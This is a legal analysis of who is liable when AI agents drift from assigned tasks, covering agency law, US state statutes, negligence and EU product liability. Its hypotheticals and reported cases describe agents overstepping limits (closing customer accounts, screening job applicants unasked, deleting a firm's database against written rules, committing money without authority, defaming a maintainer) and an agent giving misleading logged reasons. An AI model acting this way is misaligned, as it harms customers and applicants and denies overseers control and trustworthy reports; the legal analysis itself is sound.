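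An applicant could argue that giving someone an inbox to manage includes giving them whatever sorting it needs, especially once the job advertisement lists that inbox's address. Unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, the software firm agreed to deal with the manager's mail. But it never agreed to choose her staff, and common-law agency, which Chang relies on, requires both sides to agree. A court would probably dismiss the claim if the firm had clearly excluded hiring. If the firm had sold the assistant for any office task, the applicant would have a reasonable chance of avoiding dismissal.

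California's employment regulations may make her claim easier. Since October 2025, they have defined an employer's agent as someone who acts on its behalf, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises, including through an automated system. The wording Chang quotes doesn't mention delegation, but the software firm could reply that "to exercise a function" means doing an assigned job, and that nobody assigned it the screening.

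None of this affects the claim against the manager's firm. The firm is the employer, so the applicant doesn't need to show that it delegated anything.

### The Eightfold suit

Another case doesn't depend on whether anyone delegated the decision. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates for large companies. They don't have to prove discrimination. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains their theory that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If so, Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and applicants have the right to see and correct what it reports about them.

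The complaint against Eightfold says the company collects data from online sources, including social media profiles (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold also allegedly labels people with terms such as "introvert" before a human reads their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request yet.

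The theory has an advantage in a case of drift, because the FCRA can apply even if the employer never delegated the decision. But a consumer reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others, and the software firm has no such purpose. Its inbox assistant also uses only what applicants sent to the manager, and it moves their messages without reporting anything about them. Even if Eightfold loses, the firm could distinguish its own product quite easily.

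The claim would be stronger if the assistant began searching the web for each applicant and sending the manager notes on their character, because those notes would look a lot like consumer reports. The maker could still say it never meant to supply them, but that would become harder to believe after the first few complaints.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It mainly requires organisations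 to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies these duties to technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Under the statute, a developer is the party that makes or sells the tool, here the provider.

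| Duty or liability | Who has it | Does it depend on declared use? |
|---|---|---|
| Document the tool's uses, limits and training data | Provider | Yes |
| Tell people about the tool before using it | Deployer | No |
| Explain an adverse outcome within 30 days | Deployer | No |
| Offer human review where commercially reasonable | Deployer | No |
| Share liability under state discrimination law | Provider | Yes |
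| Share liability under state discrimination law | Deployer | No |

"Declared use" is a slightly too narrow label for the provider's rows, because the statute also counts uses for which the provider configured the tool or signed a contract. But a provider doesn't acquire the documentation duties just by learning that customers are using its email assistant to screen applicants. Its knowledge counts only if the use matches what it intended and contracted for.

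The law probably covers the inbox assistant. It exempts tools that a person uses solely to organise or route information for human review, but nobody reviews the low-priority folder. As under California's rules, the manager's firm would have to give notice of a tool it doesn't know it has. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so applicants can't sue over a missing notice. If the attorney general thinks the firm can still put things right, the firm normally gets 60 days to do so, which is fairly lenient towards a firm that discovers drift and stops it.

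Bans from the retailer's shop fall outside the listed areas. Refusing an instalment plan falls within lending, but the retailer might claim an exemption for fraud prevention because it had told the agent to cut refund abuse. The clinic is largely exempt if it is subject to federal health-privacy law, but it must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

Colorado's rules on contracts also favour a provider that never intended its tool for such decisions. The state normally bars a provider and a deployer from using a contract to shift damages for their own discriminatory conduct onto each other. But the ban doesn't protect a deployer that used the tool in a way the provider hadn't intended, marketed, configured or agreed to, as long as the provider met its documentation duties. So the software firm could exclude hiring from the tool's permitted uses, require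 the manager's firm to cover any discrimination claims, and have a good chance of enforcing that clause even after its own assistant buried the applications.

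## Authority: whether the agent's act counts as its principal's act

Firms act through other people, so courts long ago developed rules, known as the law of agency, for deciding which of those people's acts count as the firm's own. These rules matter here because a deployer's most natural defence is that its agent went further than anyone told it to. The retailer asked for less refund abuse but never asked anybody to ban the man with three faulty kettles, so it may say that the ban wasn't its act.

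### Four ways to answer for someone else

In common-law countries, a principal is someone who appoints another person, the legal agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must agree to this. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which the law professor Deborah DeMott drafted.

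Suppose the retailer employs a human clerk to handle refunds. She has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the retailer wants, based on what it has told her, including implied authority to take steps that nobody spelled out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a person whose principal tells her to send a document by overnight mail. If the principal didn't name a courier, she may pick one. But if he set a limit of $100 and she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

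Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. The retailer might give the clerk the title of refunds manager but privately forbid her to approve more than $50. If she then promises a customer an $80 refund, he can usually hold the retailer to it because he had no way of knowing about the limit.

Ratification is approval after the event. Say the clerk sells a returned kettle at half price without permission. If the retailer finds out and keeps the money, the law treats the sale as if the clerk had permission all along.

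An employer has to pay for torts (civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer didn't authorise the tort and wasn't careless itself. For example, a retailer that hires and trains its van drivers carefully still has to pay if one of them carelessly runs somebody over on a delivery.

### Detours and frolics

The limits of that last rule go back to Joel v Morison, an English case of 1834. A horse and cart knocked down a man crossing a street in the City of London and broke his leg. The cart's owner showed that his business didn't take it into the City, and suggested that his servants had gone there to see a friend. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if the servants took a detour while out on his business, even against his implied orders, but not if the driver was "on a frolic of his own", without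 being on his master's business at all. The jury found for the injured man and awarded him £30.

Section 7.07 of the Restatement has a modern version of the distinction. An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or "engaging in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". She acts outside it when she pursues an independent course of conduct that she doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

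An employee can even break an explicit rule and stay within the scope of employment. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because he had been trying, though recklessly, to win it passengers.

### Whether software can go on a frolic

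A deployer could use these rules to argue that it doesn't have to pay:

1. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a frolic.
2. An agent that drifts has left its assigned task and started doing something else.
3. So the deployer of a drifting agent isn't liable for what the agent decides.

This argument fails because an employee can leave his task without leaving his employer's business. The bus driver left his task in some sense, since nobody employed him to overturn buses. An employee is on a frolic when he pursues a purpose of his own, such as visiting a friend. The support agent closed accounts to reduce refund abuse, which was the retailer's own goal. If a human clerk had done the same out of excessive zeal, a court would readily find that she was on the retailer's business.

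Software also doesn't fit the rule's idea of an employee. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a Restatement comment that describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", incapable of being principals or legal agents. On that view the support agent corresponds to the cart rather than the driver, so it can't go on a frolic. Applying section 7.07 anyway gives odd results. Software may not intend anything, in which case it never intends to serve the employer. Read literally, the section would then treat any sufficiently independent behaviour as a frolic, however useful it was to the employer, which can't have been the rule's purpose.

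The retailer that deployed the agent also had a lot of control. It set the goal, connected the agent to its customer accounts and could have switched the agent off at any time.

This control is incomplete, though. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper that criticises the use of agency law for AI, points out that model trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, and that developers' instructions generally override users' for safety and security reasons. So an agent could serve somebody else's purpose. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. This resembles a shop assistant taking bribes, and it is the closest current agents come to a frolic.

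Even then, the agent served the purpose of a company that can be sued. The frolic rule assumes that an employee who went off on his own can be held liable, but when the agent is software, there is no such employee.

### Why "it's only a tool" isn't enough

Some scholars think that treating an agent as an instrument ignores how much it decides. Kolt writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". He also notes that the Restatement qualifies its position with "at present" and cites only one article in support. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law suits autonomous systems well because it already allows for legal agents who use discretion and sometimes do the opposite of what the principal wanted. Shawn Bayern replied, in effect, that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms.

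A deployer may owe less if its AI agent is treated as a tool rather than as an employee. When the brakes of a retailer's delivery van fail without warning, the retailer normally pays for the crash only if someone at the company was careless, but when the driver is careless, it pays however careful it was. A retailer that replaced its clerk with software could therefore escape liability for the same mistakes it used to pay for.

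Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems' conduct by objective standards, since the systems lack intentions, and that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting software for a person. This seems right as a principle, but an employer's liability normally depends on the employee having committed a tort, and software has no legal duties. To apply the principle, a court would have to ask whether the conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, which would be a new rule.

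Simon Chesterman raised a different objection in 2021, that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems become most autonomous, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the legal agent's actual or apparent authority. That is broadly true of contracts, but employers regularly pay for torts they never authorised. His other point, that agency law presumes the legal agent has some responsibility of its own, is harder to answer. Software has none, so nobody can recover Riedl and Desai's extra $50 from the agent.

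In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl conclude that courts and regulators shouldn't apply agency law to software directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid, such as rogue actions and conflicts of interest, and look for engineering solutions. Kolt likewise uses agency law as an analytical framework and doesn't examine how courts would apply it. He doubts that its usual remedies would work, since financial penalties may not change what software does and people may be unable to monitor software that acts so quickly. This research is useful to someone designing an agent, but it doesn't settle whom the man with the kettles can sue.

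*Agents Aren't Agents* argues more directly that the legal agent is the party that deploys the system. In its example, a literary agency uses AI to pitch a novelist's book, and the agency, not the software, is the novelist's legal agent. The retailer, by contrast, deploys the support agent for itself, so it is dealing with its own customers and needs no legal agent in between. The software provider might be the retailer's legal agent, on a theory like that in Mobley v. Workday, but this would give the customer a second defendant without releasing the retailer.

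### What courts and regulators have done

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said the airline didn't allow this. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages.

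Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That would be a surprising rule even for humans. The tribunal said the argument "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Commentators, including Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, often attribute the "separate legal entity" description to the airline, but the passage quoted by the law firm Lerners shows that it is the tribunal's own.

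Moffatt is weak authority. Small-claims decisions of this kind don't bind other courts, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (mailing-list exchange reproduced with an email from Low, 2024). It also didn't involve drift, because answering questions about fares was the chatbot's job, even though it did that job badly.

In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, it rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court could therefore attribute the words to Google without deciding whether software can be a legal agent. But Google supplies the summaries under its own name, so the case doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a retailer and a separate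 software firm.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A company whose software places an order overnight therefore can't escape the contract merely because no employee saw it. The drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, since a tool has no will of its own, though they expected that courts might have to reconsider if software became more autonomous. A federal statute of 2000 is more cautious. It requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind, but doesn't explain when it is.

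These rules deal with contracts that software makes, whereas the support agent mostly refused to deal with people. The rules still make it harder for a deployer to argue that an automated act can't be its own because nobody there knew about it.

### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, discussed responsibility for AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that a business doesn't make software responsible by giving it the power to act. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

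That is plainly right about requested decisions, but with drift, nobody told the tool to do what it did. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson answers that when companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. Brinsa thinks the PocketOS case complicates this. The coding agent that deleted the firm's database broke the firm's written safety rules, but it used an access token that allowed the deletion.

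A court might follow the bus case, under which a written rule doesn't take an act outside the employer's business if the employee was still trying to do the employer's work. The coding agent was trying to get past an obstacle in its task. Railway, the hosting company, could add that a valid token looked like permission, which is close to an argument from apparent authority. PocketOS had withheld authority in its rules but left the agent able to delete.

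Ferguson's remarks aren't law, as Brinsa points out, and they probably favour providers more than the headlines suggest. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew or had reason to know the customer would use the tool unlawfully. Under that approach, the FTC would look first to the retailer, and to the software firm only if the firm had reason to expect unlawful refusals.

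Treating an agent's act as the company's also doesn't establish that the company had a particular state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm made this point about hacking to a Senate subcommittee. The main federal hacking statute requires that a person accessed a computer intentionally, and it is hard to find that intention in anyone when an agent breaks in by itself. The same problem would arise for any wrong that requires the retailer to have acted intentionally.

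### The closed accounts

The man with three faulty kettles has more than one complaint, and authority matters differently to each. If the law entitles him to a refund, the retailer owes him the money because it sold him the kettle. He doesn't need to show that the agent had authority to refuse the refund, and the retailer can't excuse its failure to pay by proving that the agent lacked that authority.

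Suppose the agent also told him, wrongly, that the retailer never refunds faulty goods after thirty days, and he threw the kettle away. This is close to Moffatt. The message came from the retailer's own support address, so he could reasonably treat it as the retailer's statement.

The ban is less clear. A court could start with actual authority and ask what a reasonable clerk with the same goal and tools would have understood she was allowed to do, since asking what the software believed would not help. She would certainly have thought she could refuse some refunds. She might have hesitated to ban a customer without asking, though a working "close account" button would have encouraged her. If the software firm switched the button on by default and nobody at the retailer noticed, the button is weaker evidence of what the retailer wanted. But even if the ban exceeded her authority, it would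 fall within the scope of her employment, because she would still have been doing the retailer's work, though too harshly.

So the ban very probably counts as the retailer's act, but this may not get the man much. A shop can generally refuse to serve someone unless its reason is unlawful, such as his race, or it has promised otherwise. If closing his account also wiped out $60 of store credit, he could claim the $60, but otherwise the retailer would owe him nothing.

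The applicants in the manager's inbox are in a similar position. They can't invoke apparent authority, because they received no message to rely on. The filing was part of keeping the inbox under control, so it is the firm's act. The applicants then need a law that forbids it, such as the law on disparate impact.

### Finding out and keeping the benefit

Suppose the retailer's finance team notices in April that refunds have fallen by a third. In May a manager opens the list of closed accounts, reads a dozen complaints and decides to change nothing because the company likes the savings. It is hard to see how the retailer could then deny that the closures were its decision.

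Under the Restatement, a principal can ratify an act by conduct that reasonably implies consent, which includes knowingly keeping the benefit. The principal must know the material facts. In April the finance team knew only that refunds were down, which isn't enough. But the rule protects only people who don't realise they are missing something. A manager who suspects the agent is turning honest customers away, and approves the results without checking because she would rather not know, bears the risk of whatever she would have found.

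Ratification would also treat the earlier closures as authorised from the day they happened, whereas leaving an agent running in June probably wouldn't make a firm a provider under the EU's AI Act for the months before June. The retailer can't ratify only part of a single transaction, but it can decide each customer's case separately. It could reinstate the man with the kettles and keep the ban on someone who had returned forty empty boxes.

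A principal can ratify only what somebody did, or claimed to do, as a legal agent, and under the Restatement's comment software cannot be one. A court might still apply the doctrine by analogy, or it might hold that the closures were the retailer's own acts from the start and needed no ratifying. From May onwards the question hardly matters, because the manager's decision to keep the accounts closed is an ordinary human decision.

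Keeping a benefit is poor evidence of consent when a person can't reasonably give it back. If the manager with the inbox discovers the buried applications after hiring someone, she doesn't approve of the agent's screening merely by keeping the new employee. The case of Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class, is less clear. His agent couldn't undo the removal, but Andrew could still ring the gym if he learned of it. If he instead kept quiet and took the better place, he would find it hard to blame the software.

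## Foreseeability and defect: paying for the harm

Even if a court treats everything the clinic's calendar agent does as the clinic's own act, a patient who waited too long still needs a legal reason why the clinic, or anyone else, should pay for her harm. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that they were careless. Both depend heavily on what a sensible company would have expected its software to do. In a case of drift, the company will say it didn't expect the agent to act as it did.

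### How much a defendant has to foresee

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, breached it, and so caused her harm. American courts require the breach to be both a factual cause, meaning the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning its connection to the harm is close enough to make it fair for the defendant to pay.

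*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability can matter at three of these steps. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and in most states they consider foreseeability, though Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it at that stage. To decide breach, juries weigh how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available. To decide proximate cause, they compare the harm that happened with the harm the defendant should have expected.

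A jury can find a breach even if nobody could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risks. Proximate cause is a stricter test, and a claim can fail it if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

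The two sides in the clinic's case would therefore describe the event differently. The clinic would say that nobody could have expected a calendar program to send a woman with a heart condition to the back of the queue because of the words "a bit tired". The woman would say that when software decides who is seen first, it is obvious that someone ill may be seen too late.

Several scholars favour the broader description. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch would both ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI mostly fits traditional liability rules, and *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that existing tort rules are flexible enough. But courts haven't settled the matter, and two judges could easily disagree about the same accident.

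A sensible way to choose the level of description is to look at the precaution that would have prevented the harm. If a nurse had checked each short-notice offer, she would have caught the mistake whether the agent was judging patients by wording, age or postcode. The clinic could have protected the patient without foreseeing the criterion, so its inability to foresee it shouldn't matter. The description can also be too broad. "Software may do something harmful" is true of all software, so it can't separate foreseeable harms from unforeseeable ones.

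Abungu's own proposal comes fairly close to that. He would have courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, but only when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. He argues that developers shouldn't benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they chose not to use simpler models such as decision trees.

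Probably nobody could build a general office assistant out of a decision tree, so the real choice may have been between an unpredictable agent and no agent. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a company that knows its agent is unpredictable can restrict what the agent is able to do. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) proposes judging each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies, though a company might prefer to know less under that standard.

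### The cost test with numbers

The best-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under it, skipping a precaution is careless if its cost (B) is less than the chance of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

The figures in this example are invented. The manager could make her inbox assistant hold each application, along with the reply or filing it proposes, until she approves. This would take $2,000 of her time a year. Without this check, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the assistant will start screening applicants, which would cause a loss of $100,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 a year, which is more than the check costs, so leaving it out looks careless. If the chance is below 2 per cent, the expected loss is less than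 $2,000 and she can reasonably do without the check.

Nobody has measured whether the true figure is closer to 5 per cent or 1 per cent. The claimant has to prove breach, so this uncertainty counts against her. The software firm could estimate the figure by running the assistant on invented inboxes, but the manager can't realistically do that.

The cheapest adequate precaution also matters. Suppose checking the low-priority folder weekly costs $300 a year and prevents 80 per cent of the loss. At a 5 per cent risk, the check saves an expected $4,000, so skipping it is plainly careless. But once the manager does it, only $1,000 of expected loss remains, which doesn't justify spending $2,000 to hold every message.

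A 1 per cent risk may be low enough to excuse the manager but not the software firm. If the firm has 50,000 customers with the same risk, it should expect about 500 cases of unassigned screening and $50 million in losses a year. A technical limit that cost $2 million a year would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a tenth of those cases.

The $100,000 is the most doubtful figure. The manager's firm still hires somebody, so another applicant gains much of what one loses. An economist might count only the net loss, such as the hours people spent on applications nobody read and the difference between the best candidate and the one who got the job. A court would look at the claimant's own loss, but $100,000 split among 200 applicants is $500 each, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer.

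Injuries are different because the loss is so large. Suppose having a nurse approve short-notice offers costs the clinic $6,000 a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an injury that costs a patient $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000, so the clinic should pay for the nurse's time.

### Careless but not liable

Even if the manager was careless, an ignored applicant would probably lose a negligence claim. Courts in the United States and England generally don't compensate people for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damaged property. Losing the chance of a job is that kind of loss. One exception is bad advice that someone reasonably relied on, which is how Jake Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada, but the assistant gave the applicant no advice. She would need to rely on another area of law, such as discrimination law.

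Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help someone defrauded by an agent. It would do little for the applicant, because a human who ignores a job application isn't committing a serious wrong.

Under his other proposal, a claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly falls short of the safe performance people can legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule, called the malfunction doctrine. The proposal would help the injured patient because she would not have to show which decision by the clinic or the provider was careless, which is difficult when nobody decided that the calendar should do triage.

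### The defence that California removed

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule covers every company in the inbox example, because the laboratory developed the model, the software firm developed the assistant, and the manager's firm used it.

The statute keeps all other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The software firm can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the screening, and the manager's firm can still blame the software firm. A defendant could hardly name the agent as the other "entity", because that would bring back the defence the statute removes.

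The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports that the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the ban might lead courts to exclude AI-related evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The final text protects all three kinds of evidence. The committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the barred defence.

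The statute therefore closes only a small part of the gap. It matters most when the harm was foreseeable but the defendant argues that the agent's own choice broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A retailer that told its support agent to cut refund abuse could have tried this argument, because the goal implied refusing refunds. When the agent's decision was unprompted, the defendant can still present nearly the same facts to the jury as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute also gives nobody a new claim. As the committee pointed out, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the statute doesn't create strict liability (liability without fault).

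### Yao's framework

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to fill in what such statutes leave open. The proposal sorts cases by how the person and the AI system shared the planning, and takes a rule for each from existing law:

- Tool use: the person controls each step, as with a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.
- Collaborative planning: either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In the first case the user is like someone who hires an independent contractor, and generally isn't liable for methods she didn't control or approve. In the second she is like a professional with a consultant, and must check the advice unless the system hid how uncertain it was.
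- Autonomous drift: the agent abandons the user's goal for another. The user isn't liable, but the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao takes one example from the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to Heyneman's goal. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a large commitment without asking. Autonomous drift requires a step with no logged connection to the user's goal, such as when a companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm.

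By this rule, none of the three invented examples is autonomous drift. Each agent chose unauthorised means to pursue an authorised goal, so the contractor rule applies. Burying applications kept the inbox tidy, closing accounts cut refund abuse, and favouring urgent-sounding patients filled the slots.

That rule rewards vagueness. A manager who gives careful instructions controls the means and may therefore be liable, while one who types "keep my inbox under control" and stops watching may not be. This is tolerable with human contractors because the victim can sue the contractor. For AI agents, Yao would make the "developer or deployer" liable, but in an office the deployer is the manager's employer. The framework doesn't settle how to divide the loss between the employer and the developer, which is what they would dispute in court.

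The rule for autonomous drift rests on the idea of an employee's frolic, which fits software badly because an agent has no personal business to pursue. The rule also creates a problem in California, where a user who says the agent abandoned her goal comes very close to saying that it caused the harm autonomously, which she isn't allowed to do.

The categories also depend on logs. Yao would sensibly hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them, but this doesn't help when the log is complete and misleading. An agent that gives plausible but wrong reasons, as Luna did for its weekend closures, could make drift look like planning. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

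The most useful part of Yao's proposal is the "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk steps, show its uncertainty, check regularly that it's still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The standard doesn't depend on the proposal's categories, because a judge can find out whether a confirmation step existed without deciding who was planning with whom.

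### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard borrow from the law on animals. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that they rate agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how much a responsible party controls them.

| | Has an owner | Has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian | Fox |
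| More dangerous | Pit bull | Wolf |

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares low-risk AI systems to Pomeranians and high-risk ones to pit bulls. Air Canada's chatbot was low-risk, while the high-risk group includes a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients, for which a hospital can be liable. The clinic's calendar agent was low-risk when the clinic bought it, but moved closer to the high-risk group when it started judging urgency, and nobody noticed. Rules that depend on this classification would have the same weakness as rules that depend on declared purpose, because what an agent does can change after it is bought.

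The traditional common law on animals handles this a little better. The keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does, however careful he was. The keeper of a dog pays without fault only if he knew that this dog was dangerous. This is sometimes called the "one free bite" rule, and many American states have changed it by statute. Applied to agents, the dog rule would leave the clinic free of strict liability until the first complaint. But every clinic has a copy of the same agent, so once it causes harm in one clinic, the provider has notice of the danger in all of them. It would be wrong to excuse the provider from strict liability for the first harm at each of the others.

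Agents without owners seem rarer than the framework implies. Weinstock's example of an ownerless agent, the fox, spread false rumours about a software maintainer who had rejected its code. But Yao cites the maintainer's own account, which has "The Operator Came Forward" in its title, and reports that the operator had given the agent broad freedom to work and blog. The owner is also known in all three of our examples. Weinstock suggests that websites could turn away agents without a "dog collar" identifying their owner, which would help with the remaining cases.

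### Defective products in the United States

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a kettle with a loose wire. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if better instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them.

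Lawyers call this strict liability, but the term overstates how strict it is for designs and warnings. In those cases, courts look for foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, which is very close to applying the cost test to the product. Yao's rule that developers are strictly liable for autonomous drift is therefore less strict than it sounds.

The injured patient would have a good design claim. The calendar agent could have offered each free slot to whoever had waited longest, without reading anyone's symptoms, and filled the slots just as well. A warning claim would be harder. A warning that the product may rank patients by how they describe their symptoms would have been very useful, but the provider could be expected to give it only if it knew or should have known of the risk.

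American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims go ahead. Lee and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker say the claims rested partly on allegations about product design, and that the court didn't decide whether those allegations were true.

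### The revised EU directive

The EU has settled that question by listing software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The recitals to the same law, in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), add that this includes AI systems and software accessed through the cloud, and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A provider that sells its calendar agent only for filling slots may avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it can't rely on that description alone against a defect claim if clinics foreseeably let the agent choose between patients.

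The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. If she makes her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. These rules matter to her because she can't see the agent's logs.

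Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence doesn't apply if the defect is due to software that the manufacturer still controls, for example because it can send updates. So the provider can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent developed the behaviour later. It may avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. But this defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, and current science already makes it possible to test a calendar on invented bookings.

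The patient can therefore be compensated even when nobody seems to deserve blame. If the provider tested the agent carefully and saw nothing odd, and the clinic followed the instructions, it may still have been less safe than patients could expect.

### What counts as damage

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and the loss of data not used for work. The recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

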